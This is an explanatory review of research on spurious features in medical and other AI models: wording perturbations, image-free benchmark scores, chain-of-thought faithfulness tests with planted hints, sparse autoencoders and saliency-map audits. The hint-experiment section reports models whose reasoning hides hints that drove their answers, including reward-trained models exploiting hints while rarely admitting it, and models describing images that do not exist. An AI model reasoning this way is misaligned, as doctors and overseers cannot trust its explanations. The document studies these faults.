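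Nobody can find all these features by searching the training data, which is enormous and often secret. But text is easier to edit than a radiograph, where removing a marker can leave a visible patch. A sentence still looks ordinary after an exclamation mark is deleted. Much of the evidence on language models therefore comes from tests that edit the input and check whether the output changes.

### Changing how patients write

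Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether the way a patient writes changes the medical advice a model gives. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question attached, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They left out conditions that depend on the patient's sex.

The researchers made nine altered versions of each text. Five changes were mechanical: exclamation marks, typing errors, extra spaces, all lower case and all capitals. For the other four, a language model swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the tone uncertain, or made the language more colourful and dramatic. Four models then answered the patients. One of them, Llama-3-8B, also reduced each reply to three yes-or-no recommendations on whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician,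 and whether they should receive a resource such as a test.

If $T_b^{(i)}$ is the recommendation for case $i$ with the original text and $T_p^{(i)}$ the recommendation with the altered text, the rate of change over $n$ cases is

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[T_b^{(i)} \neq T_p^{(i)}\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. Language models choose their words partly at random, so advice can change even when the text does not. The researchers therefore ran the original texts again and compared the two rates. If advice changed in 20% of cases with typing errors and in 13% of repeat runs, the typing errors would account for 7 percentage points.

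On average, the alterations changed the advice about managing at home by about 7 points more than repetition did. Colourful language had the largest effect (12.9 points), but typing errors (7.0) and extra spaces (6.4) also had an effect. Advice about visits and resources changed less, by about 3 points each.

Some changes to the text affected women more than men. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Gaps also appeared when the researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped the patients by each model's guess of their gender.

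The paper emphasises that the alterations reduced care. The rate at which models switched to recommending home management for patients who needed more care rose by about 4 points. But this measure counts changes in only one direction. Suppose typing errors make a model send home five patients it had referred to a clinic and refer five others it had sent home. The rate of reduced care goes up, even though the clinic receives as many patients as before. The paper also reports that overall accuracy on these cases did not change, which would be consistent with changes in both directions. In a separate test of naming the disease in about 1,300 exam-style cases, accuracy did fall, by about 7 points on average.

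A dramatic tone might be real evidence, since a doctor could reasonably worry more about a patient who sounds desperate. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, addressed this objection by giving original and altered texts to ten physicians and five models. The correct answer for each case was the majority view of three physicians who had seen the original. GPT-4o matched that answer in 91.7% of decisions and individual clinicians did so in 90.5%, but GPT-4o's score fell by 10.1 points when the language became colourful.

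The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the alteration. Averaged over four kinds of alteration, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on these cases, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. MedGemma-27B, a medical model that had been the least accurate on the original texts, lost only 1.3. The clinicians' score changed by 0.8 points, but this doesn't show that their judgments were stable, because the researchers had selected the cases for stable majorities.

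This time, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the alterations often made them do so even more. Together, the two studies suggest that irrelevant wording makes advice less stable without pushing it in a consistent direction. The models in the 2026 study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more or less sensitive to such wording.

### Exam questions without their images

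Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test these models on medical exam questions, then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is. High exam scores can also depend on spurious features. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Each question had a short case description and at least one image.

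GPT-5 answered 80.9% of the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions correctly with the images and 67.6% without them. On questions from *JAMA*, it scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without. A good case description may be enough for a doctor too, so these results alone do not show that the model used a shortcut. Gu and colleagues selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer properly without the image. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, but GPT-5 got 37.7% right without the images and 66.3% with them. GPT-4o usually declined to answer without the images, which was the more sensible response, and so scored only 3.4%.

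To find out what the models were using, the researchers edited the answer options and kept the correct one.

| Change to the 175 questions | GPT-5 without images | GPT-5 with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

When all the original wrong options were replaced with options from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to chance, so the original options must have helped it find the right answer. Exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the correct answer, so a list with three kinds of skin cancer, for example, suggests that the answer is a skin cancer. Gu and colleagues add that models may have memorised published questions. The effect of reordering is less certain because it amounts to only ten questions.

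In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with images that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They attribute the drop to a brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers, but concede that the new images may have been harder to interpret. The result also shows that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its old answers, and at most 17% of those could have been correct for the new images.

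In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. Lucky guesses explain some of this, but far from all of it. A model that scored 66% with images and guessed among five options without them would keep about 30% of its accuracy.

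When asked about missing images, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average, across questions covering 20 subjects. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from several kinds of missing image, 200 times each, and its answers often included melanoma and heart attacks. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could still report a cancer.

To screen out questions that can be answered without the image, test designers often withhold it and tell a model to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when the prompt did not mention the missing image, so this screening can miss some of those questions.

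Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a public collection of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored every larger model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain cues in their wording or structure, but this result does not show that other models use them. The same limit applies to the networks that Zhang and colleagues built to detect sharpness and contrast.

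### The hint experiment

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language, before giving an answer. This text can serve as an explanation that a doctor can read without special training. If it were faithful, it would include the tone of the message or the pattern of the options whenever either had determined the answer.

Researchers test this by planting a hint whose effect they can measure:

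1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask the same question with a hint that points to another option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the remaining chains of thought mention the hint.

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

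If the model switches to the hinted option in 30 of 100 answers and its reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%. In the other 18, the reasoning may support the hinted option, C, using only symptoms and test results, even though the model had chosen a different answer before the hint appeared.

The best-known test of whether models mention the hints they use is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also examined training that led models to exploit hints for reward. The models used the hints more after this training but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, so a shortcut learned this way would rarely show up in the written reasoning.

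Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. He used 498 questions from general knowledge and graduate science tests, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to a hinted answer. He used a language model to judge whether the chain of thought in each case acknowledged the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not have reliably higher rates.

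The rate varied with the type of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a statement that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These higher rates do not prove that models have become more faithful. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues found 39% for the same model. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge defined acknowledgment more broadly, and the model may have changed since the earlier test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used another version of the experiment and measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a related model without reasoning training. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more informative than any single rate.

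The scoring method can change how models rank even within one experiment. Young also used a second procedure, which searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. It raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%, which moved that model from seventh place to first.

Users may see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

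*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) applied the test to medical questions. Claude followed wrong hints in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its cases, and the other two almost never did. Doctors can supply such hints unintentionally, for example by including a colleague's suspected diagnosis in the prompt. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt stated outside opinions assertively, and recommends more tentative wording.

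### What a missing hint can show

Following a hint can be reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence about the answer. The hint experiment tests whether a model's reasoning mentions the hint's influence, not whether that influence is spurious. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) separates the two questions by attributing the same answer to a professor, a friend or the user's dog, whose opinion is the only one certain to be worthless.

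That study also asks each question repeatedly without a hint to estimate how often a model picks each option anyway, because some switches happen by chance. In Young's experiment, models switched answers in 650 of the 5,976 runs with the hint about an earlier conversation. If they would have switched to the same option without a hint in 3% of the 5,976 runs, about 180 of the 650 switches would be due to chance. The reasoning in those cases would count as unfaithful even though the hint hadn't influenced the answer.

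*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option C, and the model might then find a good argument for C. That argument may have contributed to the answer, even though the chain of thought is incomplete. A doctor would still want to know about the hint, because the model would have given her different advice without it.

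Fluent reasoning is poor evidence of faithfulness because a model can write it for almost any answer. Its training texts contain many arguments that lead from symptoms to a diagnosis, so it can produce another whether or not the symptoms decided the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses this ability to create test material, by telling models the answer and asking for convincing steps that lead to it. The invented image descriptions in the study by Asadi and colleagues are also plausible but unfaithful, because they cite visual details as the basis of an answer when there was no image.

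It is easier to check whether a model's explanation omits a hint than whether a reason it gives is false. The experimenter planted the hint and saw the answer switch, so she only has to check whether the explanation mentions it. If an explanation cites a fever as the reason for a pneumonia diagnosis, she has to find out whether the fever affected the diagnosis. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests this for clinical questions by deleting the concepts that the model cites and checking whether its answer changes.

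Deleting information from the input can also give misleading results. Suppose a patient is described as having a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in the lungs. The model may still diagnose pneumonia after the fever is deleted from the description, because the other two signs are sufficient, but it may have used the fever the first time. If the deletion makes the text confusing, a changed answer may be due to the confusion or to the missing information.

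Researchers can look for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints to the questions, by checking whether a model's answers contradict each other. For example, a model might say yes when asked if one river is longer than another, then say yes when asked if it is shorter, with a persuasive argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

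### Removing features inside the model

Instead of relying on the model's own account, researchers can examine its internal activations. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, because it may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of many more parts, only a few of which are active at a time. These parts are also called features, but they are patterns inside the model and not parts of the input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activations $\mathbf{x}$ as

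$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of one internal feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active. The term $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the active features. For a sentence about a nurse, the "nursing" feature might have strength 3 and the "female pronoun" feature strength 2, with nearly all others at zero. People choose these names after looking at the texts that activate each feature most. To remove the pronoun's influence, a researcher sets the strength of the "female pronoun" feature to zero and lets the rest of the computation continue.

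Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

The researchers estimated how much setting each internal feature to zero would change the classifier's performance, and identified the 67 with the largest estimated effects. They inspected each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including several that promoted words associated with women. They removed those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

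| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 internal features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% means that it no longer followed gender. Although the further training used the original biased biographies, the edited classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, which the researchers had not used to choose what to remove. The missing information came from people's judgement that gender is irrelevant to the task, just as someone has to know that tags are printed by scanners rather than caused by diseases.

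The choice of parts mattered. Marks and colleagues tried the same with the model's individual neurons, but could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick 55 neurons to remove, accuracy in the worst group reached only 41.5%.

Gender is an easy case because readers recognise it in a list of example texts. An internal feature that responds to a hospital's habits of phrasing might look harmless to someone who had never worked there. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that part could contain a spurious cue.

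### Later results for and against

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the occupation experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. After irrelevant features were removed, accuracy in the worst group was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for general-purpose autoencoders. The advantage nearly disappeared after further training, with accuracies of 89.5% and 89.0%.

The experiment has since become a standard test of autoencoders. As *Aligned Training* (2026) describes it, a classifier learns to predict a concept such as profession from data in which gender reveals the answer. The tester then removes the internal features that encode gender and measures accuracy on balanced data. The paper's new training method scored better than the usual one on a small Pythia model. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports equal or better scores from a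 different change to training. It also cites evidence that classifiers built on autoencoder features generalise poorly to new kinds of data, a serious weakness in a tool for removing shortcuts.

A more basic problem is that two autoencoders trained on the same model may divide it into different parts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this to a few extremely large activations in some models, which can place up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. Each training run rebuilds that direction from a different set of internal features. On average, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The instability is therefore greatest among the features that someone using the method of Marks and colleagues would inspect first.

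The usual quality score can be high despite the fault. If one direction carries 99.88% of the variation, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly but misses a third of everything else still explains 99.96% of the total. Delisle and Tan found an autoencoder with almost exactly these figures. To fix the problem, they remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in a second run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

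## Experiments with deliberately planted spurious features

The hint experiments on language models work because the researchers planted the hint and could see that it had changed the answer. Researchers test explanations of image models in a similar way, but they plant the feature in the training data. They add it to the images of one class, train a model on the altered set, confirm that the model relies on the feature, and then check whether an explanation method reveals this. In an ordinary audit, a saliency map that shows nothing suspicious could mean that the model is sound or that the map is wrong. When the researchers know that the model relies on a planted feature, such a map must be wrong.

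### Planting a tag and confirming that it matters

Adebayo and colleagues trained models on 12,282 hand radiographs to sort patients into five age groups. They planted one of three features in the pre-puberty images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. They ran similar experiments on knee radiographs, which the models graded for arthritis, and on photographs of ten dog breeds.

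A model trained on tagged images could still ignore the tag, since the bones also indicate age. The researchers therefore ran a direct test. They took images that had no tag and that the model had not classified as pre-puberty, pasted in the tag, and ran the model again. The spurious score is the share of these images that switch to pre-puberty:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

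Here $f(x)$ is the class the model predicts for image $x$, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the tag added, and $j$ is the class that had the tag in training. If 180 of 200 images switch, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a planted feature, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class. They left out models between the two cut-offs, which rely on a tag only some of the time, although many real models may be like that.

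Computing the spurious score requires no explanation method. Anyone who suspects the tag can run this test and will get a clearer answer than from a saliency map. Explanations would be most useful for features that nobody suspects, so Adebayo and colleagues concentrated on that case.

### Three measures

The experiments compared maps $E_s$ from spurious models and $E_n$ from normal models, on images $x^{+}$ with the planted feature and $x$ without it. The target $g$ is an ideal map that highlights only the planted feature, and $S$ measures how alike two maps look.

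| Measure | Comparison | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model's map of an image with the feature, against the ideal map | $S(E_s(x^{+}),\, g)$ |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the feature | $S(E_s(x),\, E_n(x))$ |
| False alarm | Normal and spurious models' maps of an image with the feature | $S(E_n(x^{+}),\, E_s(x^{+}))$ |

A high score is good only for the first measure. A high cause-for-concern score means the spurious model's maps look normal, so a user would not suspect a problem from them. A high false-alarm score means a normal model's maps look like a spurious model's, so a user might reject a sound model. A variant of the false-alarm measure, $S(E_n(x^{+}), g)$, compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

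For saliency maps, $S$ was the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

The researchers tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline to the input; and Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only the positive signals as it works back through the network. The table gives the methods' scores on the hand radiographs.

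| Method | Known tag | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) | Normal model's map against ideal tag map | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

### Tags found, blur missed

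When a model relied on the tag and the image contained one, most methods' maps resembled the ideal map moderately well, and Guided Backpropagation's resembled it closely. A radiologist who already wondered whether the model relied on tags, and inspected a tagged image, would probably see the tag highlighted. The known-tag scores were higher for the dogs (0.71 to 0.88) and mostly lower for the knees (0.47 to 0.76).

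The blur scores were much lower, at most 0.35 across the three datasets. The models had passed the same 0.85 cut-off for the blur as for the tag, so they relied on both equally heavily, but the maps barely showed the blur. This fits the medical audits, in which saliency maps highlighted laterality markers but Zhang and colleagues had to build special detectors for sharpness and contrast.

However, the size of the failure is uncertain. The ideal map for blur covers the whole background, while gradient maps tend to be speckled, so even a faithful map might have scored poorly. An appendix also gives much higher figures for blur on the hand radiographs (0.49 to 0.92), under a label that the paper does not define.

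### Maps that highlight a tag the model ignores

Normal models rarely changed their answer when a tag appeared, but their maps still partly resembled the ideal tag map. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for models that relied on the tag, so it didn't help distinguish them. Integrated Gradients distinguished them better on the hand radiographs, scoring 0.46 for normal models and 0.67 for models that relied on the tag.

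This limits what a user can conclude from a highlighted tag. Suppose one model in ten relies on tags, and the map highlights the tag for 90% of those models and 60% of the others. Among 1,000 models, the map would highlight the tag for 90 that rely on it and 540 that do not. A highlight would therefore raise the probability of reliance only from 10% to about 14%. DeGrave and colleagues were right to swap the markers between radiographs after the maps had highlighted them.

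Guided Backpropagation had the highest score for a known tag, but also the highest false-alarm scores. The "sanity checks" for saliency maps, proposed in 2018 by a team that also included Julius Adebayo, help to explain why. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes them as checking how the maps change when researchers randomise a model's weights or its training labels. Randomising the weights destroys what the model has learned, so a map that looks the same afterwards cannot have depended on that learning.

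Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies showing that methods like Guided Backpropagation are insensitive to the weights in a network's higher layers. Maps from these methods could show a sharp-edged tag simply because the tag is in the image. The method would then get both a high score for detecting a known tag and a high false-alarm score. A map that changes when the weights do can still miss the feature that matters, so passing the sanity check is only a minimum requirement.

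### Concepts and training examples

The other explanation methods in the study also depended on the user's knowledge. TCAV, the concept-based method, could show that a model relied on the tag or stripes if the user tested for them, but struggled to detect reliance on the blur even then. It gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

To see whether TCAV would help a user who had not thought of tags, the researchers tested six concepts that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. The TCAV scores of normal and spurious models did not differ significantly on these concepts. This does not prove that there was no difference, but nothing in the scores would have alerted a user to the problem.

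ACE, a variant of TCAV, tries to remove the need for the user to name concepts by dividing the images into segments and testing those instead. When the researchers ran segmentation algorithms on tagged images, the algorithms separated out the tag in only 25% of the images, and segmentation did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Influence functions, which rank the training images, revealed the tag only if the user began with a tagged test image. More of the top-ranked training images were then tagged too. A common quality score for such rankings, the share of top-ranked images in the test image's class, rose when the model relied on a planted feature. In the hand experiment, every tagged training image belonged to the pre-puberty class, so a model that matched images by their tags would also seem to match them by age.

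### Different maps with nothing to compare

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret than the others. On hand radiographs without a tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39. These scores indicate weak similarity under the researchers' guide, so learning to rely on the tag seems to have changed the maps even for images without one. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods do not reveal a feature the user doesn't know about.

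Their conclusion can still be right, because the measure compares two models and a user normally has only one. Suppose a hospital buys a model that relies on tags and draws its map for an untagged hand. The map shows scattered bright points over the bones. A normal model's map would show them in other places, but the hospital has no normal model, so it can't know where the points should be. Even if it had one, the difference between the maps would not identify the tag as the cause. The measures also don't compare two normal models, whose maps might differ just as much if they were trained from different random starting points.

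The measure also assumes that the user looks only at images without the feature. In practice, someone who has never thought about tags may still come across tagged images, as the researchers who audited the COVID-19 models did. If a tag is common, its bright patch on the map might make the user suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues also investigated whether people react this way, in a study with 200 participants.

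### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal model. This tested whether a computer could learn to tell the two kinds of model apart by their maps.

For each planted feature, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on those of the remaining 30 of each. The classifier's accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and would suggest that the explanations contain no usable information about the shortcut.

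The explanations were saliency maps from Integrated Gradients, lists of influential training images, and concepts extracted from the network. The planted features were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

| Shape dataset | Planted feature | Saliency maps | Influential images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
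| dSprites | Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score was above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with maps of images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would let a person recognize that the model had a shortcut.

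They present this as evidence that explanations may help to detect unknown spurious features, but the classifier had already seen labelled explanations from 140 models, half of which relied on that feature. To use the method on the scanner model, a hospital would have to train dozens of models that relied on the tag, so it would already have to know about the tag. The classifier might also have been responding to some side effect of training on altered images. The experiment also used toy pictures, where a classifier can find regularities more easily than in radiographs.

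Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the earlier measures. They made artificial maps that were ideal, noisy or random, and scored them both ways. The random maps scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the ideal maps' 1.000, so a map can get a high similarity score without containing any information. The Explainer Divergence Scores were 0.51 for random maps and 0.82 for ideal ones. Even the ideal maps could not score 1 because, for some images without the planted feature, the correct map is the same for a spurious model and a normal one.

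This is a bigger problem for Adebayo and colleagues' absolute scores than for their comparisons. A score of 0.56 for a normal model's map means little on its own. The near-equal scores for normal and spurious models on the dog photographs are more informative, because both models' maps were compared with the same ideal map.

### Supplying the missing comparison

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a newer method that compares the model under test with two others. The method starts with a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. One comparison model learns the same diagnosis from data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels, and the other learns to predict the attribute itself.

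The method divides every image into the same regions, averages the attribution scores within each region, and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank over all the test images. If the model under test relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the model that predicts sex. But all three models might rank the lungs highly and the blank corners low, so OSCAR first removes what each ranking shares with the balanced model's. If $R_T$, $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rankings from the test, attribute and balanced models, it fits straight lines that predict $R_T$ and $R_A$ from $R_B$, and correlates the errors:

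$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(R_T - \hat{R}_T(R_B),\; R_A - \hat{R}_A(R_B)\big)$$

In the scanner example, the attribute model would be a tag detector, which would rank the corner first. If the balanced model ranked the corner 60th of 64 regions and the model under test ranked it second, the corner would greatly increase the correlation.

Achara and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs, chest radiographs and brain scans. The radiograph task was to detect fluid around the lungs. They chose 10,000 training images so that 4,975 of the 5,000 patients with fluid were women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it were men. Across the three datasets, the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlations fell towards zero for the radiographs and became negative for the celebrity photographs.

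In the radiograph experiment, a small classifier could predict the patient's sex from one model's internal representation with an AUROC of 0.92, and from that of the version trained on balanced data with an AUROC of 0.91. Both models therefore contained nearly the same information about sex, although the balanced one did much better on its worst group. The comparison of rankings detected this difference in how the models used sex, which looking for the attribute inside the model would have missed.

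In one network that classified hair colour in the celebrity photographs, reducing the influence of the regions that OSCAR had identified raised accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75%. Reducing the influence of randomly chosen regions left it at 21% on average. On the chest radiographs, reducing the influence of the regions OSCAR had identified raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered it slightly in another. This is good evidence that OSCAR finds the regions that matter in faces, but weak evidence that it does so in radiographs, where cues about sex may be spread over much of the image.

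OSCAR can detect a shortcut that people cannot see, which makes it promising for attributes such as race. But someone must already have recorded the attribute and suspected it, and the images must be aligned. OSCAR also correlates rankings of attribution scores, so any faults in the attribution method affect its results. Achara and colleagues describe these results as correlational evidence that a model relies on the attribute.

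### Leaving the model no alternative

Under the known-signal measure, a map counts as correct only if it highlights the planted feature and nothing else. But a high spurious score does not show that the model uses only that feature. If pasting in a tag nearly always changes the answer to pre-puberty, the tag can outweigh the bones, but the model may still use the bones. A faithful map would then highlight both, and would score worse on the measure for doing so.

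Zhou and colleagues criticise several planted-feature experiments on these grounds. One earlier study trained a network to tell dogs from birds in images whose backgrounds matched the label perfectly, and assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues repeated the training and found that the network could classify the images accurately from either the background alone or the animal alone.

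They solve this by making the original content useless for predicting the label. In the scanner example, they would label each image "sick" or "healthy" by coin toss, then add a tag to every image labelled "sick". Because the lungs are now unrelated to the label, any model that is right much more than half the time on new images prepared the same way must be using the tag.

They applied this to photographs of easily confused bird species. After randomising the labels, they changed the images of one class by adding a watermark or noise, blurring part of the picture, or altering its brightness or hue. They trained 100 networks, of which 70 were more than 95% accurate, and measured how much of each saliency map's total score fell inside the altered region $F$:

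$$\text{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. The result should be close to 100%, because nothing outside the region could help the network. The best of the five methods was SHAP, which divides credit for the output among the features as if they were players on a team. On average, it placed 69% of its score in the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. A map with random scores would have placed 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from random to perfect. MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* reports that most of the methods barely matched a random baseline.

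SHAP was also the only method whose maps clearly followed a watermark as the network came to depend on it. During training, the share of the score on the watermark rose with the network's accuracy. This trend was weak or absent for the other methods and alterations. SHAP also did better on larger, more visible watermarks, but auditors need the most help with features that are hard to see.

The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that its absence mattered. This is a serious weakness in medicine. In the scanner example, the tag rule classifies sick patients without a tag as healthy because the corner is empty, but a map of such an image has no tag to highlight. A doctor investigating the missed diagnoses would be looking at the images on which the maps work worst.

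Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes in some language networks and which researchers sometimes present as an explanation. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have been using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received only 8.6% of the attention.

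They advise developers to test their explanation method before using it on the real model, by training another model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. A failure would rule the method out for that kind of feature, but a method that finds a watermark may still miss blur.

### Planted words

Text suits feature attribution better than images do, because each score belongs to a whole, readable word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) experimented with film reviews and with online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They added invented words to some of the training texts and made the label depend on those words. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, the word did so only if a second invented word was also present. In a third, the label depended on the order of two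 words.

The researchers confirmed that the networks relied on the planted words by comparing models. On test texts whose labels depended on those words, networks trained with them were nearly 100% accurate, while networks trained on the original texts were 50% accurate. The researchers then measured each explanation's precision, the fraction of the planted words that appeared at the top of its ranking. The table shows the range of precision over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut for two kinds of network, BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that reads words in sequence).

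| Method | Precision on BERT | Precision on LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, from a placeholder word | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The simplest method, measuring the size of the gradient, worked very well on BERT but scored about 0.5 on most of the LSTM tests. The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, and averaging them instead of taking their overall size reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Each network was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

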